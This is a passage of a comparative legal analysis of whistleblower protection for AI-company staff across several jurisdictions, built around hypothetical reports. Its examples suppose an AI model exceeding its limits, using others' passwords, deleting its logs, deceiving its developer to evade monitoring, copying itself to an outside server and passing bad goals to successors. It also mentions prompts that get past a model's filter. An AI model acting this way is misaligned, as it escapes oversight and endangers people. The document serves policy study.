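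The description of the report mentions neither personal data nor outside computers. Without facts like these, the report falls outside the Japanese law and probably the Korean one. Even if the annex lists the AI Basic Act, the Korean law would cover the report only if a duty backed by a sanction also applied to a model the company has not released.

The EU verdict is "arguable" because Koivula and Koch raise a doubt about purely internal use. The worker would have a stronger case if managers planned to sell the model next month, because she could then report a breach that was very likely to occur.

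Under a danger test, a court would have to assess many small chances of harm. Suppose the model performs 1,000 tasks a day and exceeds its limits in 40 of them, or 14,600 times a year. If each of these events has a 1 in 100,000 chance of seriously hurting someone, for example by disabling software that a hospital relies on, the chance of at least one serious injury is about 14% in the first year and about 52% over five years.

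A British tribunal that asked whether an injury was more likely than not would therefore reach one answer for the coming year and another for the next five, and section 43B does not specify a period. The worker should have a stronger case if the tribunal asked whether the model was likely to endanger people, since it exceeds its limits every day. She would almost never know the chance of harm each time the model exceeded them. She would have the logs and a list of the systems the model could reach, and the tribunal would have to judge whether these showed a danger.

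France does not require any particular probability of harm, but the Défenseur des droits excludes mere dysfunctions, which seems to rule out a model that sometimes opens the wrong folder. A model that uses other people's passwords and has internet access seems much more like a threat, so the French worker has a good argument if she explains what the model could do next.

SB 53 covers internal use and models that evade their developer's control. But it protects the worker only if there is also a material risk of a disaster that meets the Act's thresholds, and a danger to public health or safety. A model that can reach a power company's control system might satisfy these conditions. One that can reach only the developer's own code probably would not, unless that code would be dangerous if misused.

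The Act's other duties may be more useful to her. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight, and must comply with that framework. If the company promised in its framework to suspend any model that used passwords without permission, and managers did not suspend this one, any employee in California could report the violation.

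METR (2026), which evaluates frontier models, lists quarterly reports on internal use among the Act's obligations. But the Act requires the company to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that never made an assessment would have nothing to summarise. The worker would then have to show that the company's framework required one.

The duty to report critical safety incidents could also help her. It mostly concerns incidents that have already caused harm, but it also applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. If the model deleted its own logs after using the passwords, she could argue that the company was breaking the law by not reporting it. LawAI criticises the Act for not protecting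 people who only warn that an incident may happen.

Under S. 1792, she might do best to rely on the entry on security vulnerabilities. It covers any security lapse that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or other means. The danger does not have to be substantial or specific. If the model had left a password where outsiders could find it, or had copied itself to an outside server, she could report that even if she could not name anyone at risk of injury.

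If the lapse did not expose the technology, she would need the bill's danger clause. Sayidali and colleagues argue for that clause with a case, based on the Hugging Face incident, in which an employee foresees that a model under test may escape. Their case is easier than this one because they assume the employee believes the danger to the public is substantial and specific. Here the company would deny that the danger was substantial and specific, and point to months of use without an injury.

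### A safety promise that the company has dropped

Suppose the company promised on its website that outside experts would test every new model before release. In March, managers decided to stop these tests because testing delayed each launch by six weeks. In October, the promise was still on the website, and the chief executive repeated it at a conference.

The company can usually drop a voluntary promise without breaking any law. The false statement is more likely to be illegal, so the worker should focus her report on it.

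California's law is the clearest on this. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and bars large ones from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. If the promise was in the framework, breaking it was also a violation. The company could have avoided both violations by changing the framework, publishing the new version with its reasons within 30 days, and correcting its website.

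The Act excuses a statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The company might have this excuse for a statement made in early April by a press officer who had not heard about the decision. The excuse would be hard to believe by October, especially from a chief executive who had approved the change.

The ban covers only catastrophic risk and the framework, so a promise to protect children from harmful conversations might fall outside it. A worker in California would then have to look for another breach of law. The part about following the framework also applies only to large frontier developers. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only one LawAI knew of. The only other company publicly known to have trained a model above the threshold was xAI. The number has probably grown since then.

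S. 1792 covers only violations of federal law, so a breach of SB 53 would not count. But federal law prohibits companies from deceiving consumers or investors. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes a July 2024 complaint in which OpenAI employees argued that the company's failure to meet its public safety commitments was a knowing misrepresentation to investors, and therefore securities fraud.

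The same argument could work under S. 1792, and more people could use it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act mainly protects people who work for listed companies, but the bill would also protect staff at a private AI company who reported that it had misled its shareholders. The worker would still need grounds to think the promise mattered to investors or customers. This is plausible if a bank chose the company's model because outsiders had tested it, but less so if nobody outside a few research institutes had noticed the promise.

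Wilson and colleagues point out that relying on securities law is flawed because staff at a company that had made no safety commitments would have no false statement to report, even if its model were equally dangerous. They propose also protecting employees who tell the government that their company has violated its public commitments. This would cover the promise report without any argument about whom the company misled, but it would not help staff at a company that had promised nothing.

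The EU's whistleblower directive lists the main European law on unfair commercial practices towards consumers. Under that law, a business can mislead consumers by claiming to follow a code of conduct while breaking a firm and verifiable commitment in it, if the commitment is important enough to affect what an average consumer would buy. "We will have outsiders test each model" is firm and fairly easy to verify, whereas "we take safety seriously" is neither. If the company sold only to businesses, this law would not apply, and the worker would have to rely on another listed law.

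If the promise came from the company's framework under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, she could also rely on the AI Act. Breaking the Code does not in itself infringe the Act, but a company that has stopped its outside tests may no longer be assessing systemic risk as Article 55 requires. Her report would then cover poor safety work as well as a false statement.

British law covers a breach of any legal obligation, so the worker does not need to find the right law on a list. She could argue that the company had misled its customers or broken a contract that included the promise. The entry on concealment would help her only if the company was hiding another listed matter, such as a danger to health. Secretly skipping tests to save six weeks does not qualify by itself, but it might if the model had already shown dangerous abilities.

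The French worker has a simpler task. Misleading consumers can be a crime in France, and even if this statement was not a crime, she could argue that the public and the government were relying on tests that no longer took place. Her employer might reply that the change was a minor procedural one. That would be persuasive if the company had dropped a promise to publish a yearly safety newsletter, but not if it had ended the only outside check on its models.

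Korean and Japanese workers also have a chance of protection here, even though their laws treat the other reports less favorably. False statements to investors and consumers are old problems, so legislators in both countries have had time to punish them and list the relevant statutes. Korea's annex includes the Capital Markets Act, and Japan's list includes the Financial Instruments and Exchange Act. These two laws are most useful if a publicly traded company repeated its promise in a formal document for shareholders, because a conference remark is not a securities filing. If the company advertised the tests to customers, a listed law against misleading advertising may apply.

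### A warning about the pace of research

The researcher who makes the pace report has watched her company hand more and more of its work to AI systems. These systems now write most of the code that trains the next model and choose many of the experiments. She thinks people will soon be unable to check this work, and that a model with bad goals could pass those goals to its successor without anyone noticing. As far as she knows, no model has done this. The company has broken no rule.

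Her warning may be the most important of the four, but it has the least protection. In deciding whether a danger is "substantial and specific", American courts discount harm that depends on speculative conditions or is far in the future. She cannot say which model will escape control, when it will escape, or what it will do. If she could give a probability, say 5% within ten years, the size of the possible disaster might help her, but a court would still ask what defect or event the figure was based on.

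The bill also requires a failure to appropriately respond, and it is unclear what response she would want. If the company slowed its research while its competitors carried on, the danger might hardly change. She could more easily complain about a practice the company could fix by itself, such as letting AI systems approve their own changes to the training code.

Under SB 53 she has the same difficulty with the word "specific", and she also has to connect the danger to a single incident. The Act requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, which she could use if she believed in good faith that her information showed a danger the Act covers. But LawAI warns that the Act protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. She might therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under the Act if a manager identified her and she lost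 her job.

The public policy exception in many American states may not help her either, though Stephen Kohn is optimistic about it. Wilson and colleagues say courts have required the worker to identify a specific statutory violation, which this researcher cannot do.

In Britain, the worker's first difficulty is that tribunals require information rather than opinion, and "We are automating research too quickly" is an opinion. She may well know figures that would count as information, such as "People reviewed 80% of the changes to our training code in January and 15% in October." A tribunal would then have to decide whether she could reasonably believe that these figures tended to show a likely danger to somebody's health or safety, though a fall in code review is far removed from such a danger.

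The same figures would help her more in France. They would let her describe how her own employer has stopped checking work that could affect everyone, rather than join a public debate about how fast AI should develop, which the Défenseur would probably not accept as a report. The French verdict is barely "arguable" because a judge could call the lack of checking a threat to the general interest without deciding how probable the disaster was.

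An EU worker could report a missing risk assessment. Article 55 requires the company to assess systemic risks, and the Code of Practice tells signatories always to consider loss of control. If the company sells models that came out of automated research but never studied how that research affected the risk of losing control, she could report the omission as a breach without anyone having to agree with her predictions.

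Congress may create a similar opening. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the reworked FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. If Congress passed both that bill and S. 1792, and the company told the government that people still reviewed most of its training code, the researcher could use her figures to report a violation of federal law. If the company had disclosed the figures honestly, the FRONTIER Act would not help her.

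### What explains the pattern

Korea, Japan and the EU all use a listed-law test, but the result for the weapon report differs in each because their laws place different duties on AI developers. EU legislators required developers to reduce serious risks in general, while Japan's AI law contains no duty backed by a penalty. A country with a listed-law test can therefore protect many more AI whistleblowers without changing its whistleblower law much, but only if it regulates AI developers.

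A danger test has a different weakness, as the promise report shows. If the company stops its outside tests and the next model happens to be harmless, it has deceived people without endangering them. SB 53's danger clause would not cover this report, but its ban on false statements does. The 2026 cases of AI agents entering outside systems suggest that computer-crime laws and laws against false statements already apply to some AI conduct that people think of as unregulated. A worker who can't easily prove her fears about a model may find that her company has also said something untrue about it.

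"Arguable" is the most common verdict, with 12 of the 28, and no law clearly protects the internal-model report. That is unfortunate, because outsiders are least able to discover this kind of information themselves. Customers, academics and journalists can test a released model and may find the danger without help from staff, but nobody outside the company can test a model that only its employees use.

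## The costs of a broad test, and laws that combine a list with a danger clause

A list of statutes leaves a worker who reports a new kind of danger unprotected until legislators add a law that covers it. Supporters of a list think a broad test would do more harm than good. They argue that a list lets workers check whether a report qualifies and lets employers see what they may be sued over, and that a listed law usually comes with an authority that can act.

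### What a list makes easier

Checking a list of laws works best in old industries. An employee of the Japanese confectioner probably knew that the ice cream had to meet an official standard, because food hygiene rules were part of the job. An AI tester has no such training, and if she finds nothing on a long list, she can't easily tell whether the list omits her subject or she missed the right entry. In Korea, if her employer sues her in response, she must prove for herself that the Act protects her, according to Segye Ilbo.

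Employers need certainty less than workers do, because they become liable only if they retaliate. A company that is unsure whether a report qualifies can investigate it without retaliating against the worker who made it.

A broad test has a cost for employers. Suppose a manager has recorded six months of missed deadlines and plans to dismiss an engineer in June. In May the engineer reports that the company's next model is dangerous. If the law presumes that a dismissal soon after a report is retaliation, as Japan's now does, the company has to prove its real reason in court. It should win if its records are good, but it will still have to pay its lawyers. A broader material scope gives more employees something they could report before they are dismissed.

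The argument about authorities is the best of the three. A ministry that enforces a listed statute can inspect the company and order it to change, but when a worker reports a danger that breaks no law, there may be no authority with the power to act. However, a legislature can create an office to receive such reports and give it the power to act on them, without limiting protection to a list.

### What the evidence measures

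Korea ought to be a good place to measure how many workers a list excludes. Park Yu-bin (2026) reports in *부패·공익신고 늘지만 보호 신청 인용은 6% 남짓…80%는 ‘종결’* that the Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission received 16,253 reports of corruption or harm to the public interest between January 2024 and August 2026. The commission granted only about 6% of requests for protection and closed about 80%.

The numbers for protection are even lower for public interest reports alone. Korean public bodies handled 5.31 million of these reports in 2023 and 8.21 million in 2024, according to Herald Business's *복기왕, 공익신고자보호법 개정안 대표발의* (2026). Whistleblowers requested protection only around 80 to 100 times in each year, and the Commission granted one request a year.

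The annex does not explain all of this. A request can also fail because the worker withdraws it, settles with her employer or cannot show retaliation. The National Assembly's research service attributes the low number of requests partly to procedure, because whistleblowers have to apply separately for protection and many do not know they can. To measure the effect of the annex, the Commission would have to count the people it turned away because they had reported a breach of an unlisted law.

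The nearest figure concerns a different statute, the anti-corruption law. Kim Myung-hoon, writing for the legal news site Lawfact, describes the Commission's analysis of 3,239 corruption reports from a six-month period around 2018 that it had closed or passed to other bodies because they did not meet the law's definition or its other conditions. The largest group, 938 reports, were complaints about how public bodies had handled their business. People also reported officials for being lazy or rude. This suggests that the public understands "corruption" more broadly than the law does, and people probably understand "public interest" at least as broadly.

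Some of the Korean problems would remain under any test. The Commission had 639 whistleblower protection cases in 2025, up from 169 in 2021 (Kim Hyo-jin, 2026, *부패·공익신고자 신변보호 요청, 최근 9개월간 108건*). In 2025, 106 cases exceeded the legal limit of 90 days, and the slowest case on record took 942 days. A broader law would do little for someone who waits that long for a decision. OhmyNews reports that Lee Ji-moon, who campaigns to abolish the list, also asked for more investigators at the Commission.

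Britain has a more detailed study, but it does not measure the effect of scope either. Grant Thornton's *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025), which the government commissioned, draws on a review of 67 publications, six focus groups, and interviews with 14 whistleblowers, eight employers' representatives and 13 people from regulators and other prescribed persons. The researchers warn that their sources lean towards bad experiences, and reach no overall verdict on whether the law works.

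Several participants found the phrase "public interest" vague, and some regulators said it was hard to explain, which supports the worry that broad wording confuses people. But the phrase is an extra condition in British law, so the complaint is weak evidence about the entry on danger to health or safety. One regulator said that as many as 90% of the disclosures it received were outside its remit, though many of these may have been accurate reports sent to the wrong office.

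Grant Thornton also examined seven years of employment tribunal statistics, up to March 2021. Whistleblowing claims ended in the employee's favour 38% of the time, compared with 42% for all types of claim. Other publications report a success rate of only 3% to 21% after a full hearing, so the 38% presumably includes many settlements. If Britain's fairly broad test had attracted a great many hopeless claims, the gap would probably be wider than four percentage points. But this is weak evidence, because a whistleblower has to prove different things from someone claiming unpaid wages.

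To find out why claims fail, the researchers collected 6,784 tribunal documents and used an AI model to extract the reasons for each decision. They checked its answers against 25 cases they had read themselves and abandoned the analysis because the model was not accurate enough. The study therefore cannot show how many workers lost because they had reported the wrong subject and how many lost for other reasons, such as failing to prove why they were dismissed.

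Evidence from AI staff is more limited. *Call on AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, a post by AIWI, describes interviews with current and former employees, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using it. People who agree to be interviewed by a whistleblower organisation may be unusually worried, and the interviewees' complaints concern company procedures more than the law.

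AIWI has also developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its questions cover awareness and evaluation of possible concerns, barriers to speaking up, and reporting channels. Every question is optional, and respondents need not name their employer. The survey could show how many people stay silent, but it would provide evidence about material scope only if it also asked whether they stayed silent because no law had been broken.

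Research lacks a comparison of similar workers under narrow and broad laws. New York could provide one, because in January 2022 it began to protect reports of danger that don't allege a legal violation. Researchers could compare retaliation claims there before and after the change with claims in a state that kept a narrower law. Official counts of reports should be used with care, because they can depend on how an agency defines a report. For example, after Britain's Pensions Regulator changed its policy, the number of disclosures it recorded fell by 99.9% in a year.

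### False alarms

A broad test will probably produce more reports that turn out to be wrong, but a list does not prevent them. In 2019, under a listed-law test, 440 Korean public bodies handled about 2.99 million public interest reports and confirmed 67.7% of them, according to Moon (2020), in *202,000 Public Interest Reports in 2019 Confirmed Suspicions*. Nearly a million were not confirmed, though some of these may have been true but impossible to prove. Most reports probably came from members of the public, so the confirmation rate for employees could be quite different.

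More false alarms can be worth accepting. Suppose an AI safety office receives 12 reports a year under a listed-law test, and eight reveal a real problem. Under a danger test it receives 36, of which 12 reveal a real problem. The share of useful reports falls from two thirds to one third, but the office learns of four more problems. If one investigator needs two weeks to check a report, the 24 extra reports take 48 weeks, or about one person's working year. That seems worthwhile if even one of the four problems is a model that can help someone make a weapon.

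A law that protects a person who reports a risk does not require anyone to believe her. The office that receives her report can read the test results, ask the company for an explanation, and do nothing more if the explanation is good. A broad test would be much more burdensome if every report instead delayed a launch.

Employers often invite more reports than the law protects. Several that Grant Thornton interviewed accepted concerns from volunteers, suppliers and others outside the legal definition of a worker, because they wanted to know about problems in their business. Many organisations also accept reports on a wider range of subjects than the law covers. They evidently think the extra reports are worth reading, though this doesn't prove that they would welcome more lawsuits.

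### Hazardous details and trade secrets

LawAI warns that an overbroad whistleblower law could endanger people by protecting public disclosures about dangerous capabilities. Suppose a tester finds prompts that get past a frontier model's filter and produce usable instructions for making a nerve agent. If she publishes the prompts as evidence, she may help people who want to make one.

It also warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models could enable theft. A company could hire a competitor's engineer and have her bring her old employer's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research.

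Both warnings are right, but they are poor reasons to limit protection to breaches of law. The ten prompts are equally dangerous whether or not the release breaches a law such as Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. The risk depends on who receives the prompts, and the tester can reduce it by reporting that the model gave usable instructions in 14 of 50 trials and sharing the prompts only with an expert who needs to repeat the test.

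In the United States, an employee who wrongfully discloses a trade secret can face a lawsuit or criminal charges. The federal immunity for confidential disclosures, however, covers only those made "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". A New York engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law may therefore be protected against dismissal but have no immunity if the company sues her over the test results she attached.

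She might be able to fit her report within the immunity by also reporting that the company misled its customers, if she reasonably suspects that it did. But the company could then argue that she was not acting "solely" to report a violation, since she was mainly worried about the danger. A court might reject this argument, or decide that a disclosure that a whistleblower law protects is not wrongful in the first place, but she cannot count on either outcome.

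Cancelling secrecy agreements does not fully solve this problem. According to Bloomberg Government, the federal AI whistleblower bill would override nondisclosure agreements, but trade-secret law applies even to an employee who never signed one. Congress could address this by extending the immunity to disclosures about substantial and specific dangers. Ganz and Koch propose a broader immunity, from both civil and criminal liability, for any disclosure the whistleblower law protects.

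The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 is broader. Under Article 5, a company's claim must fail if the person disclosed the secret to reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and acted to protect the general public interest. "Misconduct" and "wrongdoing" probably include some lawful conduct, since "illegal activity" already covers breaches of law. When Germany adopted the rules, its government gave the example of a company that uses child labour in a country where this is legal.

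A tester could plausibly argue that releasing a model after ignoring test results like hers is misconduct. She would have more trouble if the company had taken every reasonable precaution and the model was still dangerous, because she would be revealing a danger but no wrongdoing. Her purpose also matters under this rule, whereas the EU's whistleblower directive does not require good motives.

The whistleblower directive also makes it lawful to disclose trade secrets in a report that meets its conditions, but the report must concern a breach. An engineer in an EU country with a breach-only law could therefore have a defence if her employer sued her for revealing a lawful danger, but no whistleblower protection if it dismissed her. The New York engineer could be protected against dismissal but have no defence if her employer sued.

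### Limiting who may receive a report

A better way to protect sensitive information is to limit who may receive it. LawAI suggests that if companies are worried about trade secrets, a danger test could protect only reports to a designated government office or hotline that handles information securely. This would protect a tester who brings her prompts to the office, but not an engineer who brings model weights to her new employer.

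Bullock and Arnold argue that such an office would help whistleblowers as well as companies. Without one, an official who receives an alarming test result may not know whom to tell or how to share it safely. They also think the office is worth building before anyone knows which AI risks will prove serious.

This approach fits how many whistleblowers already behave. About three quarters of the people who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission had first tried to raise the problem inside their organisation, according to *Call on AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*. Their reports succeeded and were mostly about financial wrongdoing, so AI staff may behave differently. Companies would also have to let staff raise the right subjects internally. AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels* reviewed what seven frontier developers had published about their reporting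 channels and found wide differences in scope.

The drawback is that a single office may be slow, lack technical staff or answer to a government that wants the model released. If the law protects no other external route, a worker who then reports elsewhere risks retaliation. A sensible law would therefore also protect reports to a wider audience under stricter conditions, such as when the office has ignored an immediate danger.

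### The Australian provision

Australia's Corporations Act 2001 combines a list, a danger clause and restricted recipients. Since July 2019, section 1317AA has protected a worker who has reasonable grounds to suspect "misconduct, or an improper state of affairs or circumstances" in relation to a company. Without limiting those words, it also specifically covers conduct that:

- breaches the Corporations Act or one of several named laws on banking, insurance, pensions and consumer credit;
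- is an offence against any other federal law that carries at least 12 months in prison;
- represents "a danger to the public or the financial system".

The list gives certainty to workers who can find the right law, and the danger clause can cover those who can't. A bank employee can look up the Banking Act. The tester can rely on the danger clause. According to guidance from the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the corporate regulator, a significant risk to public safety can qualify even if no particular law has been broken. She needs only grounds to suspect, which is a lower standard than belief.

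The section would probably cover the weapon report from the earlier comparison. It might also cover the internal-model report, because a company whose managers let a model exceed its limits in 4% of tasks could be in an "improper state of affairs". It would still be difficult to cover the pace report, because the researcher would have to identify conduct that represents a danger.

The Act protects reports to the company's officers, senior managers and auditors, to ASIC and the banking regulator, and to lawyers who are giving advice. A worker can tell a journalist or a member of parliament about an emergency only if she has already reported it to a regulator and given written notice. She must also have reasonable grounds to believe there is a substantial and imminent danger to health, safety or the natural environment, and she may disclose only what is needed to inform the recipient of that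 danger. The tester could tell a journalist that the filter doesn't work, but she would have no good reason to hand over the ten prompts.

The Act has two weaknesses as a law for AI. Its danger clause follows a list of mainly financial statutes, so a court might interpret "danger to the public" narrowly. ASIC supervises companies and markets, and it has no obvious power to stop a lawful model release. Still, Australia makes retaliation a crime even when the whistleblower reported only a danger, which is some evidence against the Korean Commission's argument that criminal penalties for employers require a precise list.

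### Adding a danger clause or a safety duty to a list

A country that wants to keep its list could add a catch-all clause to protect reports of serious danger that no listed law covers. Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency mentioned this kind of clause in 2018. A worker would look for a listed law first and use the clause only if she found none.

If the danger clause followed a list of 500 statutes and covered "other serious matters", a court might decide that those matters had to be breaches too. The clause should state that no breach is necessary, which Korea did not do when it added "equivalent" public interests. Legislators who share the *Halet* dissenters' worry about vague wording could limit the clause to dangers to life or health, or reserve criminal penalties for retaliation over reports of listed breaches.

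Legislators could instead put a general safety duty in a listed statute, as the EU did with Article 55. For example, Korea could require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from endangering people, let a ministry order them to correct a failure, and add the statute to the annex. This solves the problem of finding an authority, because the ministry that receives the report can also act on it.

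Whistleblower protection that depends on a safety duty has all the limits of that duty, as protection tied to Article 55 does. A residual danger clause could cover a warning about a research model, or about a model that is dangerous despite every reasonable precaution, so a country has good reason to adopt both the duty and the clause.

But a danger clause cannot replace the list, because some breaches don't endanger anyone's health. In 2024, for example, former OpenAI employee Suchir Balaji spoke out about the company's use of copyrighted material to build ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Government.

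### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's recommendations

In their July 2026 guide for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a think tank, Ganz and Koch recommend combining an any-law test with a danger test. They would protect reports of violations of state or federal law and reports of dangers to public safety, health or national security. They argue that a new AI law should protect reports of violations even where older laws already do, because it may cover people the older laws leave out, such as outside evaluators.

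They would protect a report whatever the worker's motive and even if the information was already known. They would also protect warnings that safety staff give as part of their ordinary work.

The guide is an advocacy document, and its evidence for broad protection is limited. It cites a finding that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Because fraud is already illegal, the finding supports protecting whistleblowers in general but does not show that protecting reports of lawful dangers works equally well.

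New York's law, the guide's preferred model, is also narrower than what the guide recommends. It requires a danger to be "substantial and specific" and does not mention national security. A legislator who copied its wording would probably leave the pace report unprotected. Bullock and Arnold quote a 2025 Colorado bill that might do better. It would have covered a "substantial risk to public safety or security" even if the developer was complying with every law, and the quoted phrase omits "specific".

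Ganz and Koch would protect reports to managers, law enforcement, regulators and members of Congress. They do not recommend protecting public disclosures in the United States because they consider this unprecedented there. That claim is slightly overstated, since Teresa Chambers, the Park Police chief, got her job back after speaking to a newspaper, though she was a federal employee and the guide is mainly about private companies. Leaving out public disclosures may make a bill easier to pass, but it gives a worker no protected way to warn the public if every official ignores her.

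The guide also recommends that agencies have access to technical AI expertise and publish anonymised figures on how many cases they receive, how long the cases take and how they end. If agencies also recorded whether each worker had reported a breach, a danger or both, legislators could see how often workers were protected only because of a danger clause.
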